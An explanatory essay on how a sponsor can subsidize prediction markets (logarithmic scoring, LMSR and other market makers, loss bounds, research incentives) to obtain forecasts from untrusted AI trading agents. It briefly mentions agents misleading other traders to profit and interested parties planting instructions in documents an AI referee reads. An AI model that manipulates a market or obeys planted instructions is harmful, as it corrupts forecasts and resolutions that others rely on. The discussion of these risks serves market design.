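# How much subsidy buys honest forecasts from many untrusted AI agents

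## What the sponsor pays for and whom it cannot trust

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and nothing otherwise, should trade at roughly the probability that traders give the event, so its price can serve as a forecast. Most of these markets are funded by people who like to bet. In some, a sponsor, the party that wants the forecast, provides a subsidy instead by agreeing in advance to lose money to whoever improves the forecast.

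A research funder might want to know whether a published psychology result will replicate, meaning that a second team repeating the study will find the same effect. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes markets on this sort of question, one per study, with contracts for "will replicate" and "will not replicate". People with $25 each to invest per market traded alongside software agents that the researchers had set up themselves. Suppose the funder instead admits any AI agent that arrives with a deposit. An operator (a person, a company or another system) controls each agent, and the funder knows nothing about the operators.

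Agents like these already trade. In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers can connect their own agents (Galanis, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, 2026). In September the investing app Public began letting its customers' agents trade on Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets (Grigera Naón, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, 2026). A Public customer approves a set of fixed rules, and the agent cannot trade outside them. These rules protect the customer, but whoever is on the other side of the trade cannot learn from them why the customer wanted it.

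### Paying one agent for one probability

If the funder pays an agent a flat fee for a probability, the agent earns the same whatever number it gives. A proper scoring rule bases the payment on both the report and the outcome, so that an agent maximizes its expected payment by reporting the probability it believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. A flat fee is proper only in the weak sense, and it gives the agent no financial incentive to be honest.

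The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. If the agent gave probability r to the outcome that came true, the sponsor pays a + b ln(r), where a and b are amounts of money fixed beforehand. If b is $100 and a is set so that a report of 50% earns zero either way, the payment is $100 × ln(r/0.5).

An agent that believes the study has a 70% chance of replicating, and reports 70%, receives $33.65 if it replicates and pays $51.08 if it does not. Its expected profit is 0.7 × $33.65 − 0.3 × $51.08, or $8.23. If it exaggerates to 90%, it receives $58.78 or pays $160.94, for an expected loss of $7.14. Understating its belief at 60% reduces its expected profit to $6.07. In general, an agent that believes p and reports r expects b[p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)], plus a constant. The slope with respect to r is b[p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which is zero only at r = p. Because the curve bends downward everywhere,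 the honest report maximizes the agent's expected profit.

Forecasting sites score people this way. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Metaculus uses the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, a quadratic alternative. The guarantee assumes that an agent cares only about its expected payment, and most of the trouble with untrusted agents comes from that assumption.

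### Paying many agents once

Now suppose twenty agents all believe the probability is 70%. If the funder scores each one separately, the expected total payment, calculated at 70%, is about $165 for a number that one agent would have supplied for $8.23. A twenty-first such agent would add another $8.23 to the expected cost and perhaps no information. Paying per report also rewards repetition. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a sponsor that paid a monitor to gather evidence on whether certain datasets had been released. When the sponsor paid per report rather than for new evidence, the record filled with repeated reports, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world.

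The funder then has to combine twenty numbers into one, but the right answer depends on how much the agents' evidence overlaps, which the reports don't show. Suppose two agents both start from even odds and report 70%. If they read the same paper, the combined answer is 70%. If they found independent pieces of evidence, the odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9) and the combined answer is about 84%. The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the research on pooling opinions in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) and found it mostly discouraging. He cites a result about three reasonable-looking requirements: events independent in every individual forecast stay independent in the pooled one, pooling before or after updating on news gives the same forecast, and so does pooling before or after dropping a variable. Any two of these requirements together force the pooled forecast to be a copy of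 one individual's.

Hanson's way out was to have the agents share one scoring rule in sequence. There is always a current forecast. Any agent may replace it, and the agent's payment is the score of its new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced. Suppose the funder opens at 50%, and three agents move the forecast to 70%, back to 60%, and up to 90%. With b still at $100:

| Move | If the study replicates | If it does not |
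|---|---|---|
| First agent, 50% to 70% | +$33.65 | −$51.08 |
| Second agent, 70% to 60% | −$15.42 | +$28.77 |
| Third agent, 60% to 90% | +$40.55 | −$138.63 |
| Paid by the sponsor in total | $58.78 | −$160.94 |

The bottom row is exactly what a lone agent reporting 90% would have received. Each forecast in the middle enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the opening and closing forecasts affect the total, however many agents took part and however often. Hanson (2007) means this when he says in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that groups cost no more than individuals. A group that ends up better informed than any one member costs more than that member would have, but the sponsor gets more information. The sponsor can avoid paying for what it already knew by opening the market at its own best guess.

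An agent that trades only once still does best by reporting honestly after this change. It cannot alter the forecast it replaces, so the subtraction takes a fixed amount off its payment and does not change which report is best. Chen and Pennock (2010) point out in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that an agent that can trade again can earn more by first misleading the others and then correcting their mistakes. Agents can also owe money, so Hanson has each of them deposit the most it could lose, which is $138.63 for the third agent in the table.

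The same arrangement can run as an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. The version that uses the logarithmic rule is called the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. Its liquidity parameter, b, sets both how much money it takes to move the price and the most the sponsor can lose.

### Why a market with few traders needs somebody to lose money

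An ordinary betting market needs no sponsor, but it can fail to reveal what the agents know. Suppose only one agent has seen the raw data from the original study, and it offers to buy "will replicate" at 60 cents. The other agents know they have no special information and can guess that the buyer probably does, so none of them sells and the price doesn't move. Economists call the general result the no-trade theorem, which says that rational traders with nothing to hedge should refuse to trade when they can win only from one another. A market maker that expects to lose money solves this problem because, as Chen and Pennock put it, the traders' game then has a positive sum.

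Real betting markets get around the theorem because some people bet for fun, but those people bet on subjects they enjoy. Trading on Kalshi and Polymarket doubled between May and July 2026, and Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, attributes most of the growth to sports. A 2026 forum post, *how ai will save prediction markets*, puts science and technology at about 1.2% of a year's volume on the two platforms. A question about one psychology study will not attract many people who are happy to lose money on it.

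Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, expects AI to change this. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes him on "millions of mini-markets" for small decisions. In a passage that the forum post reproduces, he suggests that even $10 of volume could bring out decent information, with a small subsidy per question. Cheap agents do make it cheaper to get a dull question examined. But the forum post relies on agents whose owner can force them to take part, and the funder can't force a stranger's agent to do so. That agent will take part if it expects to profit, and some of that profit has to come from the funder.

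The reason to pay strangers for forecasts is to learn things the sponsor cannot get by asking its own models, such as a failed pilot replication that nobody published. Commenters under the post suggest asking five AI systems and taking the median instead of running a market, and they are probably right for questions that any good model can answer from the public record. Someone replying in the same thread similarly argues that a market is worth having when the information is hard to reach, and that otherwise paying ten experts may do as well.

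### Honesty, research and a good price are separate purchases

"Paying for a forecast" can mean paying for a truthful report, for the effort of finding something out, or for an accurate combined price. A subsidy can buy a truthful report without the other two.

Truthfulness alone costs very little. Even with b at one cent, an honest report earns the agent the highest expected payment, provided the agent has no other motive. However, the agent may truthfully report that it has no idea.

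Paying agents to do research costs more than paying them to report honestly. The *WINE 25 proper tutorial*, a 2025 set of slides on scoring rules, separates the two by comparing what an honest agent expects to earn after learning something with what it would have earned on its starting belief. Suppose an agent begins at 50% and could, by reanalysing the study's data, arrive at either 70% or 30% with equal chance. With b at $100, the reanalysis raises its expected payment by $8.23. If the computing and the data cost $30, a sensible operator skips the work, even though the rule is strictly proper and the agent reports honestly. Sharing the rule in sequence improves the incentive in one respect, because an agent earns nothing for repeating work already reflected in the price.

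An accurate combined price also requires the agents to reason well, because Hanson's rule leaves them to combine the evidence. Of the two agents with independent evidence, the first moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. The second agent's own evidence also points to 70%, but if it reports that, it changes nothing and earns nothing. It should infer that the first agent's move came from different evidence and raise the forecast to 84%. The payment rewards it for getting this right but doesn't ensure that it can. In the hardest of the four puzzles that Galanis gave to groups of AI traders, the median market priced the correct answer at 0.5, though the traders' private clues together were enough to determine it.

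### Agents the sponsor cannot tell apart

Suppose the price jumps from 50% to 90% overnight. The agent that moved it may have seen the replication team's early results or misread the abstract, and the funder can't tell which from the trade alone.

An agent that knows nothing is the mildest problem. It either recognises its ignorance and leaves the forecast alone, or trades and loses money on average to agents that know better. It does damage when it trades last and nobody corrects it, or when the sponsor pays agents for taking part. Adding a flat sum to every payment, so that agents seldom lose, would attract exactly the agents that know nothing. Rules that require trading carry a similar risk. The replication markets required each human participant to make at least three trades, which keeps a market active but also produces trades from people who have no reason to make them.

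A manipulator is an agent that benefits outside the market from the price itself. For example, a funder might renew grants when the forecast is above 85%, and one operator might work for the study's author. The operator's agent believes the probability is 70%. It expects to gain $8.23 by moving the forecast from 50% to 70%, but to lose $7.14 by moving it to 90%, so manipulating the forecast costs it $15.37 in expectation. If the grant is worth more than that to the operator, and no later trader pushes back, the forecast will stay at 90%, which the agent doesn't believe, even though the scoring rule has worked as designed.

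The remaining problem is that one operator can control many accounts, known as Sybil identities. If the funder had scored agents separately, an operator with twenty accounts would have collected twenty payments for one belief. Under the sequential rule, an operator gains nothing by splitting one move into twenty smaller ones, because the intermediate terms in the sum cancel. The accounts can still mislead anyone who counts twenty agreeing traders as twenty separate opinions, and defences against that need a separate discussion.

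Agents with different operators can have nearly the same effect without any deceit. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran ten language-model traders in an LMSR and found that they tended to be right or wrong together, far more often than if their errors were independent. Even if the funder verified every identity, it could still have fewer independent forecasters than accounts.

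### Somebody has to settle the question

Every payment so far depends on resolution, when the outcome is known and the bets pay out. Hanson assumes that someone can eventually verify the outcome with little controversy. The rest of the argument relies on a strong form of this assumption, that the question resolves publicly and correctly.

The resolution of a bet can fail over a single word. In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement, but a $345 million Polymarket contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The decision passed to anonymous holders of a crypto token, nine of whom controlled half the votes (Dina, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, 2026). Another dispute arose over timing, when Polymarket traders bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but disclosed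 the sale on June 1, and the market settled at "No" (Protos, *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*). Two traders sued for breach of contract (The Block, *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026).

Bad resolution cheats the winners and also changes what the scoring rule elicits. An agent maximises its expected payment by reporting the probability that the sponsor will *record* a yes. If an agent is 90% sure a study will replicate, but thinks the referee will recognise only 80% of successful replications and never mistake a failure for a success, its best report is 72%, which the sponsor would read as doubt about the science.

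An operator that can influence the referee can profit more directly. Chen and colleagues warn that interested parties may publish misleading evidence or plant instructions in documents that an AI referee will read. They want each question's referee to be separate from anyone trading on it, and the admissible sources to be fixed before trading opens. For the replication question, the funder would have to name the laboratory, sample size and statistical test in advance.

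If the outcome will never be known, a sponsor can use peer prediction, which scores each agent against the other agents' reports. Chen and Pennock explain that, under certain conditions, an agent's best response is to be honest if the others are honest. That is hard to assume of strangers, and an operator with twenty accounts can supply the reports its own agents are scored against.

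## Computing the most the sponsor can lose

Under Hanson's rule, the sponsor pays the score of the closing forecast minus the score of the opening forecast, so the most it can lose is the largest possible difference between those scores. This maximum is easier to compute when the rule is written as a program that sells contracts, which is how agents usually encounter it.

### The cost function and the bound

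Suppose a question has n possible outcomes, and for each one the market maker sells a contract that pays $1 if that outcome happens. Write q_i for the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold, and q for the whole list. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, define the LMSR by a cost function,

C(q) = b ln(e^(q_1/b) + e^(q_2/b) + … + e^(q_n/b)).

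An agent whose trade changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of contract i is the slope of C, which is the cost per contract of a very small purchase:

p_i = e^(q_i/b) / (e^(q_1/b) + e^(q_2/b) + … + e^(q_n/b)).

The prices lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the sponsor can read them as probabilities. Buying a contract raises its price and lowers the others. As with the scoring rule, only the start and end points affect the total cost.

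The sponsor's loss follows from taking the logarithm of the price formula, which gives b ln(p_i) = q_i − C(q). If outcome i happens, the sponsor owes q_i dollars and has collected C(q) − C(0). It therefore loses

q_i − C(q) + C(0) = b ln(closing price of i / opening price of i).

*LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) derives the same identity for a market that opens at any prices. The winning contract's closing price is always below 1, because reaching 1 would take infinitely many contracts. The loss is therefore always below b ln(1/opening price). The sponsor doesn't know which outcome will win, so it has to budget for the worst case, b ln(1/p), where p is the lowest opening price. When all n outcomes open at the same price, p is 1/n and the bound becomes b ln n.

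The bound is proportional to b but grows only slowly with the number of outcomes. At b = $100, it is $69.31 for two outcomes, $138.63 for four and $230.26 for ten.

### One market with b at $100

The funder opens its replication market at 50%, with b at $100, and sets aside $69.31. An agent then buys "will replicate" until the price reaches 90%. The ratio of the two prices is now 9 to 1, so the agent has bought 100 × ln 9, or 219.72 contracts. The agent pays C(219.72, 0) − C(0, 0) = 100 ln(10) − 100 ln(2), or $160.94, an average of about 73 cents per contract.

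If the study replicates, the contracts pay $219.72 and the agent gains $58.78. If it does not, the agent loses $160.94 to the sponsor. The scoring rule gave the same payments for a single report of 90%.

The market maker can always pay what it owes. It now holds the funder's $69.31 and the agent's $160.94, and it owes at most $219.72, so at least $10.54 will be left. This $10.54 is also the most that later traders could gain in total by correctly pushing the price from 90% towards certainty. An agent that thinks 90% is too high can buy "will not replicate", and any winnings would come partly from the first agent's stake.

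Suppose the funder has good reason to think the study will replicate, and opens the market at 95% to avoid paying for what it already knows. To set that price, it starts the count at 294.44 "will replicate" contracts that nobody owns. The lowest opening price is now 5%, so the cap rises to 100 ln(20), or $299.57. The funder loses that much only if the study fails to replicate and the traders predict the failure.

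A more confident opening forecast requires a larger reserve but lowers the expected subsidy, which is the sponsor's average loss. Hanson shows that a sponsor who opens at its own honest forecast expects to lose at most b times the entropy of that forecast, a measure of how uncertain it is. At 95%, the funder has a 95% chance of losing up to $5.13 and a 5% chance of losing up to $299.57, for an average loss of at most $19.85. If it had opened at 50% and the traders had worked out the answer, it would have lost close to $69.31 whatever the answer was.

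A sponsor that can risk only $69.31 can still open at 95% by lowering b to $23.14, but this makes the price much easier to move. Moving a contract's price from p to p′ costs b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)), so an agent could lower the forecast from 95% to 50% by spending $14.85 on "will not replicate", compared with $64.19 when b is $100. Opening at 80% with b at $100 is a compromise that caps the loss at $160.94. A sponsor with hundreds of questions should care more about its average loss than the cap on any one question, so it makes sense to open each market at the probability it believes. A sponsor with one question and a fixed budget may prefer to open closer to 50% and pay traders to tell it what it already believes.

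### Why no market maker is deepest at every price

In the LMSR, b sets both the sponsor's maximum loss and the depth of the market. Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, prove that no other formula gives more depth at every price for the same maximum loss. They measure depth as instantaneous liquidity, the number of contracts an agent would have to buy per unit of price movement at the current price. In a two-outcome LMSR this is b/(p(1 − p)), so the market is shallowest at 50% and deepens towards the extremes.

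The argument is easiest to follow on a graph of the price against the number of contracts sold. The price of "will replicate" starts at $0.50 and climbs towards $1 as agents buy. Each contract costs its buyer the height of the curve at that point and pays $1 if the study replicates, so the sponsor's greatest possible loss is the area between the curve and the line at $1. If one market maker has more depth than another at every price, its curve climbs more slowly and the area above it is larger. So if two market makers have equal areas and one is deeper at some prices, the other must be deeper at other prices. The proof covers smooth market makers that treat all outcomes alike and open at equal prices.

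Chen and Pennock also calculate the least a sponsor must risk to guarantee a minimum depth. With two outcomes, a sponsor that wants a depth of at least ρ at every price must risk at least ρ/8. The LMSR at b = $100 has a loss cap of $69.31, and its depth never falls below 400 contracts per unit of price. A sponsor could guarantee the same minimum depth with a cap of $50. The extra $19.31 buys more depth near prices of 0 and 1. The market maker that needs only the $50 cap has a straight-line price curve and is built from the quadratic rule that Good Judgment Open uses for scoring. However, its price reaches exactly 1 after a finite number of purchases, and after that no agent can gain by confirming the forecast.

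The opposite choice is a constant-product market maker, a design now common in cryptocurrency trading. For a two-outcome question, it is the same as a market maker that Chen and Pennock derived from a logarithmic utility function. The sponsor converts its deposit into pairs of one "yes" and one "no" contract and puts them in a pool. Each pair is worth $1 because exactly one of its contracts will pay $1. An agent who wants "yes" also converts its money into pairs, adds the "no" contracts to the pool, and takes out "yes" contracts until the product of the pool's "yes" and "no" holdings returns to its value before the trade. The price of "yes" is the fraction of contracts in the pool that are "no". The sponsor can lose at most its deposit, because agents can only take contracts that are already in the pool.

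Here are the three designs with the same worst-case loss of $69.31, all opening at 50%:

| | Quadratic rule | LMSR | Constant product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts per cent of price movement, at 50% | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| The same, at 90% | 5.5 | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| The same, at 95% | 5.5 | 21.1 | 33.5 |
| Sponsor's loss if the price stops at 90% and the answer is yes | $66.54 | $58.78 | $46.21 |

Above a probability of about 86%, the constant-product pool gives a sponsor more depth for its money than the LMSR does. A sponsor that needs to tell 97% from 99.5% gets more depth from the pool than from the LMSR or the quadratic rule, but either of those is better for telling 40% from 60%.

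In *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, Shabashev (2025) gives practical reasons why the play-money site Manifold chose a constant-product design. People find contracts in a pool easier to understand than a cost function, and no single value of b suits thousands of markets that users create themselves. He also shows that such a pool can lose most of its value. If a sponsor deposits $100 and traders buy until 10 "yes" and 1,000 "no" contracts remain, the price of "yes" is 99%. If the answer is yes, the pool is then worth $10.

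A plain constant-product pool that opens at 33% would leave the sponsor holding 50 spare "no" contracts out of a $100 deposit, which amounts to a side bet. Manifold instead weights the two holdings by the opening probability, as x^p y^(1−p), so the whole deposit goes into the pool and the sponsor can lose at most $100, even if the market opens at 95%. At that opening price, the pool is exactly as deep as an LMSR with b at $100, whose cap would be $299.57. Manifold's cap is lower because its pool gets shallower than the LMSR as the price falls. An agent can move the price from 95% to 50% for $15.86, about a quarter of what it would cost in that LMSR.

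The LMSR has another advantage that the table doesn't show. If an agent bets that a study will replicate *if* an earlier study in the same series does, the bet doesn't change the probability that the earlier study replicates. Hanson proves that, with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property. A sponsor with related questions probably wants it, because it lets agents bet on a link they understand without changing forecasts they know nothing about.

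### Letting the depth grow with trading

The sponsor has to choose b before it knows how many agents will take part. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, Li and Vaughan give the example of an election market. The LMSR price is the same after traders have bought 100 Democratic contracts and no Republican ones as after they have bought 10,100 and 10,000, and a new trade moves it by the same amount in both cases. The price depends only on the difference between the two totals, so heavy trading doesn't make it less sensitive to new trades. Li and Vaughan report that practitioners regard the choice of b as a "black art".

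The sponsor could remedy this by changing b during trading, but doing so carelessly removes the cap on its loss. Suppose b is $200 and the price is 50%, and an agent learns that the sponsor is about to halve b. The agent buys 219.72 contracts for $138.63, which raises the price to 75%. When b drops to $100, the price rises to 90% without any further trades, and the agent sells everything back for $160.94. It has made $22.31 without taking any risk or knowing anything about the question. Raising b creates the same opportunity for an agent that sells before the change and buys back after it. If the sponsor keeps lowering and raising b, it can lose an unlimited amount.

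Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) found a safer way to set b, as a fixed fraction of the total number of contracts outstanding. The sponsor's worst-case loss then depends only on the opening value of b. For example, if the fraction is 5% and the market opens with 1,000 of each of two contracts, b starts at $100 and the most the sponsor can lose is $69.31. When there are 10,000 of each, b is $1,000, but the maximum loss is still $69.31.

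Traders pay for the added depth. In this example, each contract costs about 53.5 cents when the two sides are level, so a pair costs $1.07 and pays $1. The sponsor can profit if enough people trade on both sides. But an agent that puts the probability between 46.5% and 53.5% has no reason to trade, so if nobody trades, the sponsor learns only that the agents' estimates fall in that range. The sponsor also can't let traders sell contracts to the market maker, because anyone could then sell a pair for $1.07 and owe only $1. An agent that wants to sell "yes" has to buy "no" instead.

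Untrusted agents can also inflate trading volume. In the example, an agent that bought 9,000 pairs, at a net cost of about $624, would make the market ten times as deep and the price much harder for anyone else to correct. The sponsor receives that money, which protects its budget but doesn't keep the forecast accurate.

A cleverer formula can't remove all of these drawbacks. *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2020) reports a result by Othman's group that three properties can't hold together: the cost of an order doesn't depend on how an agent splits it up, buying one of every contract always costs exactly $1, and depth responds to volume. Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues, in *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, go further and allow prices to depend on the entire history of trades. They list five things a sponsor would like:

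- a bounded loss
- no risk-free profits for traders
- a contract whose price never falls when people buy it
- depth that grows with volume
- a gap between buying and selling prices that shrinks as volume grows

They prove that no market with at least two contracts can have all five properties. Assuming the last four, they construct trades that make the sponsor's loss unlimited. Traders buy so much of one bundle that they can then buy any quantity of some other position at a fixed discount to its highest possible payout. The LMSR has every property except growing depth. Li and Vaughan's markets have a gap between buying and selling prices that widens with trading, and the new design that Abernethy and colleagues propose allows a contract's price to fall after a purchase.

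*Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) applies volume-based depth to a different market maker and can rule out risk-free profits, but it does not prove that the sponsor's loss is bounded. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for a market maker that blends several cost functions with different depths and shifts their weights as trading continues. Whenever a shift could lower the cost function, the agent trading at that moment pays a fee equal to the largest possible drop, which prevents the $22.31 trick.

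If the blend includes LMSRs with b at $50, $100 and $200, the sponsor can lose at most $138.63 plus a small amount that depends on how sharply the formula blends them. The sponsor has to reserve enough for the deepest market it might run, even if the market never gets that deep. The fees can also make it unprofitable for agents to offer small corrections. In simulations, the depth rose during sustained trading and fell as the market maker's risk built up, but the simulated traders weren't trying to exploit the rule that changes the depth.

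A fixed b seems better for a single replication question. The sponsor gives up some stability if many agents arrive, but it can state its largest loss in one line that anyone can check. A question that attracts heavy trading may not need the subsidy for long. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Polymarket began with an automated market maker and moved to an order book, where traders deal with one another, and that prediction markets with substantial volume now use order books.

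### Where and when the money goes

A cap of $69.31 limits the sponsor's total loss, but it doesn't determine whether the money pays for early research or is spent in the last hour before the result, or whether most of it is spent while the forecast is near 50% or near 99%. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu worked out how to control both in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (July 2026).

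Moallemi and colleagues start from the value of the pool at each price, which is how much the sponsor still stands to lose on average if that price is correct and traders eventually learn the answer. For the LMSR, this is b times the entropy of the current forecast. With b at $100, the sponsor has $69.31 left to lose at 50%, $32.51 at 90% and $5.60 at 99%. Each time news changes the true probability, the market maker's price is briefly out of date, and the trader who corrects it takes a little of this value. The paper measures the rate at which this happens with loss-versus-rebalancing, a measure from decentralized finance. The rate is half the curvature of the value function times the variance of the price movements, so it depends on both the market maker and how news arrives.

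Moallemi and colleagues call a market maker uniform if it loses the same fraction of its remaining value per unit of news at every price. The constant-product pool is uniform when each piece of evidence shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by a similar amount. It isn't uniform for a question like a sports match, where the price is the chance that a randomly wandering score ends above zero. For such a question, the pool's fractional loss rate is about 2.8 times as high at 99% as at 50%, and it grows without limit as the price approaches certainty. Applying the formula from Moallemi and colleagues to the LMSR gives a rise of only about 40% over the same range. They also show how to construct an exactly uniform pool for any pattern of news in a broad class.

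Uniformity matters most when outsiders supply the money, because they would otherwise withdraw it whenever the price entered a costly range. In the model in *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), a provider that wants to make money stops adding depth when the next dollar would lose as much to informed traders as the provider expects to recover from later ones. A sponsor that wants the forecast doesn't have this stopping point and may not want uniformity. If the funder renews grants at a forecast of 85%, it would rather spend its subsidy near 85%. Moallemi and colleagues say their method extends to such uneven designs.

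The timing of the loss depends on how much liquidity the sponsor leaves in the pool each day. Take the sports-match pattern, a uniform pool, and a question that closes in 100 days. If the funder puts in $50 at an opening price of 50% and leaves it there, it expects to lose all $50, and half of that goes in the last 25 days, when each bit of news moves the price most. To spread the loss evenly, it can shrink the pool in proportion to the square root of the time remaining:

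| Day | Depth, as a share of the opening depth | Expected loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 |
| 50 | 71% | $12.50 |
| 75 | 50% | $18.75 |
| 99 | 10% | $24.75 |

The total expected loss falls to $25, while the worst case remains the original $50. Unlike the careless change in b, each withdrawal removes "yes" and "no" contracts in proportion and leaves the price unchanged, so agents can't profit from knowing the timetable. But on day 99 an agent can move the forecast with a tenth of the money it would have needed at the start. A sponsor that needs an early answer may prefer another schedule from Moallemi and colleagues, which starts with $100 in the pool. The expected loss is still $25, but about $16.67 of it comes in the first 50 days.

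Their mathematics assumes that the fair price moves continuously and that traders correct the quote at once. But when a laboratory finishes analysing a replication, the probability jumps from perhaps 60% to nearly 0% or 100%. The first agent to see the result can then take most of what is left in the pool, and a smooth schedule won't prevent this. The funder would do better to close trading before the laboratory knows the answer. The LMSR's cap holds with or without jumps, because its derivation assumes nothing about how the price moved between opening and close.

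### Many questions at once

If the sponsor runs ten separate yes/no markets with b at $100, the caps on its losses add up to $693.15. It may also want to know how the questions are related, for example whether two studies that used the same method will fail together. A single LMSR over all 1,024 combinations of answers has a cap of b ln(1,024), which is also $693.15. In general, the sponsor can lose at most bM ln 2 on M yes/no questions and all their combinations, so including the combinations doesn't raise its maximum loss.

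Prices are hard to compute because each one requires a sum over all the combinations. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved that exact LMSR pricing is intractable in general for several kinds of combined bet, even when traders may place only very simple ones. Giving every combination its own small market makes the computation easy but costs the sponsor far too much, because the sponsor pays for the same information in every market that includes it. For ten questions, the separate caps on the sponsor's loss would add up to about $355,000.

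Moshrefi and colleagues propose a compromise in which each combination has its own market, with starting prices based on those of the simpler combinations inside it. They replayed the trades people made on the exchange Kalshi during 83 basketball games. Independent markets would have lost $174,050, and theirs would have gained $31, but traders in a replay can't react to the new prices. They guarantee a worst-case loss that grows with the square of the number of questions, but only if traders are informed, report honestly and bet mostly on small combinations. A sponsor that admits strangers' agents can't count on any of this, so it should rely on the bM ln 2 bound and keep each joint market small enough to price exactly.

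## Setting the subsidy high enough to pay for research

A sponsor can keep its maximum loss as low as it likes by choosing a very small b, but then no agent will find research worthwhile. Chen and Pennock describe the market maker's loss as the cost of gathering information. With the LMSR, the sponsor can calculate how much information it will buy at a given b.

### What an agent expects to earn

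Suppose the price of "will replicate" is p and an agent believes the probability is q. Its most profitable trade moves the price to q. It then gains b ln(q/p) if the study replicates and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, and one of these amounts is negative. Weighting them by the agent's own belief gives its expected profit:

b [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The part in brackets is the KL divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, so b is the price the sponsor pays per nat. The agent that moved the forecast from 50% to 70% expected $8.23 because the divergence was 0.0823 nats and b was $100.

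Small corrections to the price earn very little. With b at $100 and the price at 50%, an agent that believes the probability is 60% expects to earn $2.01, and one that believes it is 55% expects to earn 50 cents. Halving the disagreement cuts the profit to about a quarter, so paying for research that only refines a forecast is expensive.

The same formula gives the sponsor's average loss. Moshrefi and colleagues show that, if the closing price is the right probability, this loss is b times the KL divergence of the closing price from the opening price. When b is $100, a move from 50% to 90% costs the sponsor $36.81 on average.

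### The lowest b that pays for research

An operator deciding whether to pay for research doesn't know what it will find, so it has to average the profit over the possible findings. The average is b times the information that the finding adds to the price. This information is the expected fall in entropy, the measure of uncertainty that also set the limit on the sponsor's average loss. Research is worth doing only if

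b > cost of the research / information it adds.

Suppose an agent can reanalyse the original study's data for $1 and get a verdict, "sound" or "unsound", that is right two times in three. If the price starts at 50%, the verdict moves the agent's estimate to either 67% or 33%. Either way, entropy falls from 0.6931 to 0.6365 nats, a reduction of 0.0566 nats. To cover the agent's $1 cost, the sponsor must set b to at least $17.66. At that minimum, the sponsor's worst-case loss is $12.24.

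The sponsor should expect to lose much less than $12.24. At this b, the agent wins $5.08 if its verdict is right and loses $7.16 if it is wrong, for an average gain of $1, which just covers the research. The rest of the $12.24 is a reserve in case some trader knows a lot more.

The floor rises steeply if the sponsor opens the market at a confident forecast. At an opening price of 95%, the same verdict adds only 0.0109 nats, because an unreliable reanalysis shouldn't change a confident forecast much. The sponsor would need a b of about $91 and a reserve of about $274 to pay for the same $1 of work, and might reasonably decide the work isn't worth buying.

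An operator has to pay for research and also has its stake locked up until resolution, which is slow for replications. If the operator could earn 10% elsewhere over the year it has to wait, the minimum b rises from $17.66 to about $40, and the agent will stop buying at 61% instead of 67%. Paying interest on deposits would remove most of the cost of waiting, and would probably cost less than raising b.

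### Why agents stop before they are certain

Suppose the first agent has moved the price to 67%, and a second agent can buy a verdict that is equally reliable and makes its mistakes independently. If the new verdict agrees with the first, the price should go to 80%, and if it disagrees, back to 50%. On average the new verdict adds 0.0504 nats, so it is worth slightly less than the first. An agent that buys an exact copy of the first verdict earns nothing, because the copy adds no information.

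The value of another independent verdict keeps falling as the price moves away from 50%:

| Price before the research | Information from one more verdict | b needed to cover $1 | Worst-case loss, if the market opened at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0566 nats | $17.66 | $12.24 |
| 67% | 0.0504 nats | $19.82 | $13.74 |
| 80% | 0.0365 nats | $27.40 | $18.99 |
| 89% | 0.0226 nats | $44.17 | $30.62 |
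| 94% | 0.0127 nats | $78.53 | $54.43 |

With b at $20, new agents buy verdicts until the price reaches 80% or 20%. On average, that takes 3.6 verdicts and costs the sponsor $3.85. The forecast will still be wrong one time in five. To get agents to buy another verdict at 80%, the sponsor has to raise b above $27.40.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a general version of this problem in 1980. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which applies their result to prediction markets, explains that prices can't be perfectly informative if information is costly. Some mispricing has to remain, or nobody could recover the cost of research. In an LMSR, the sponsor sets the amount of mispricing by choosing b.

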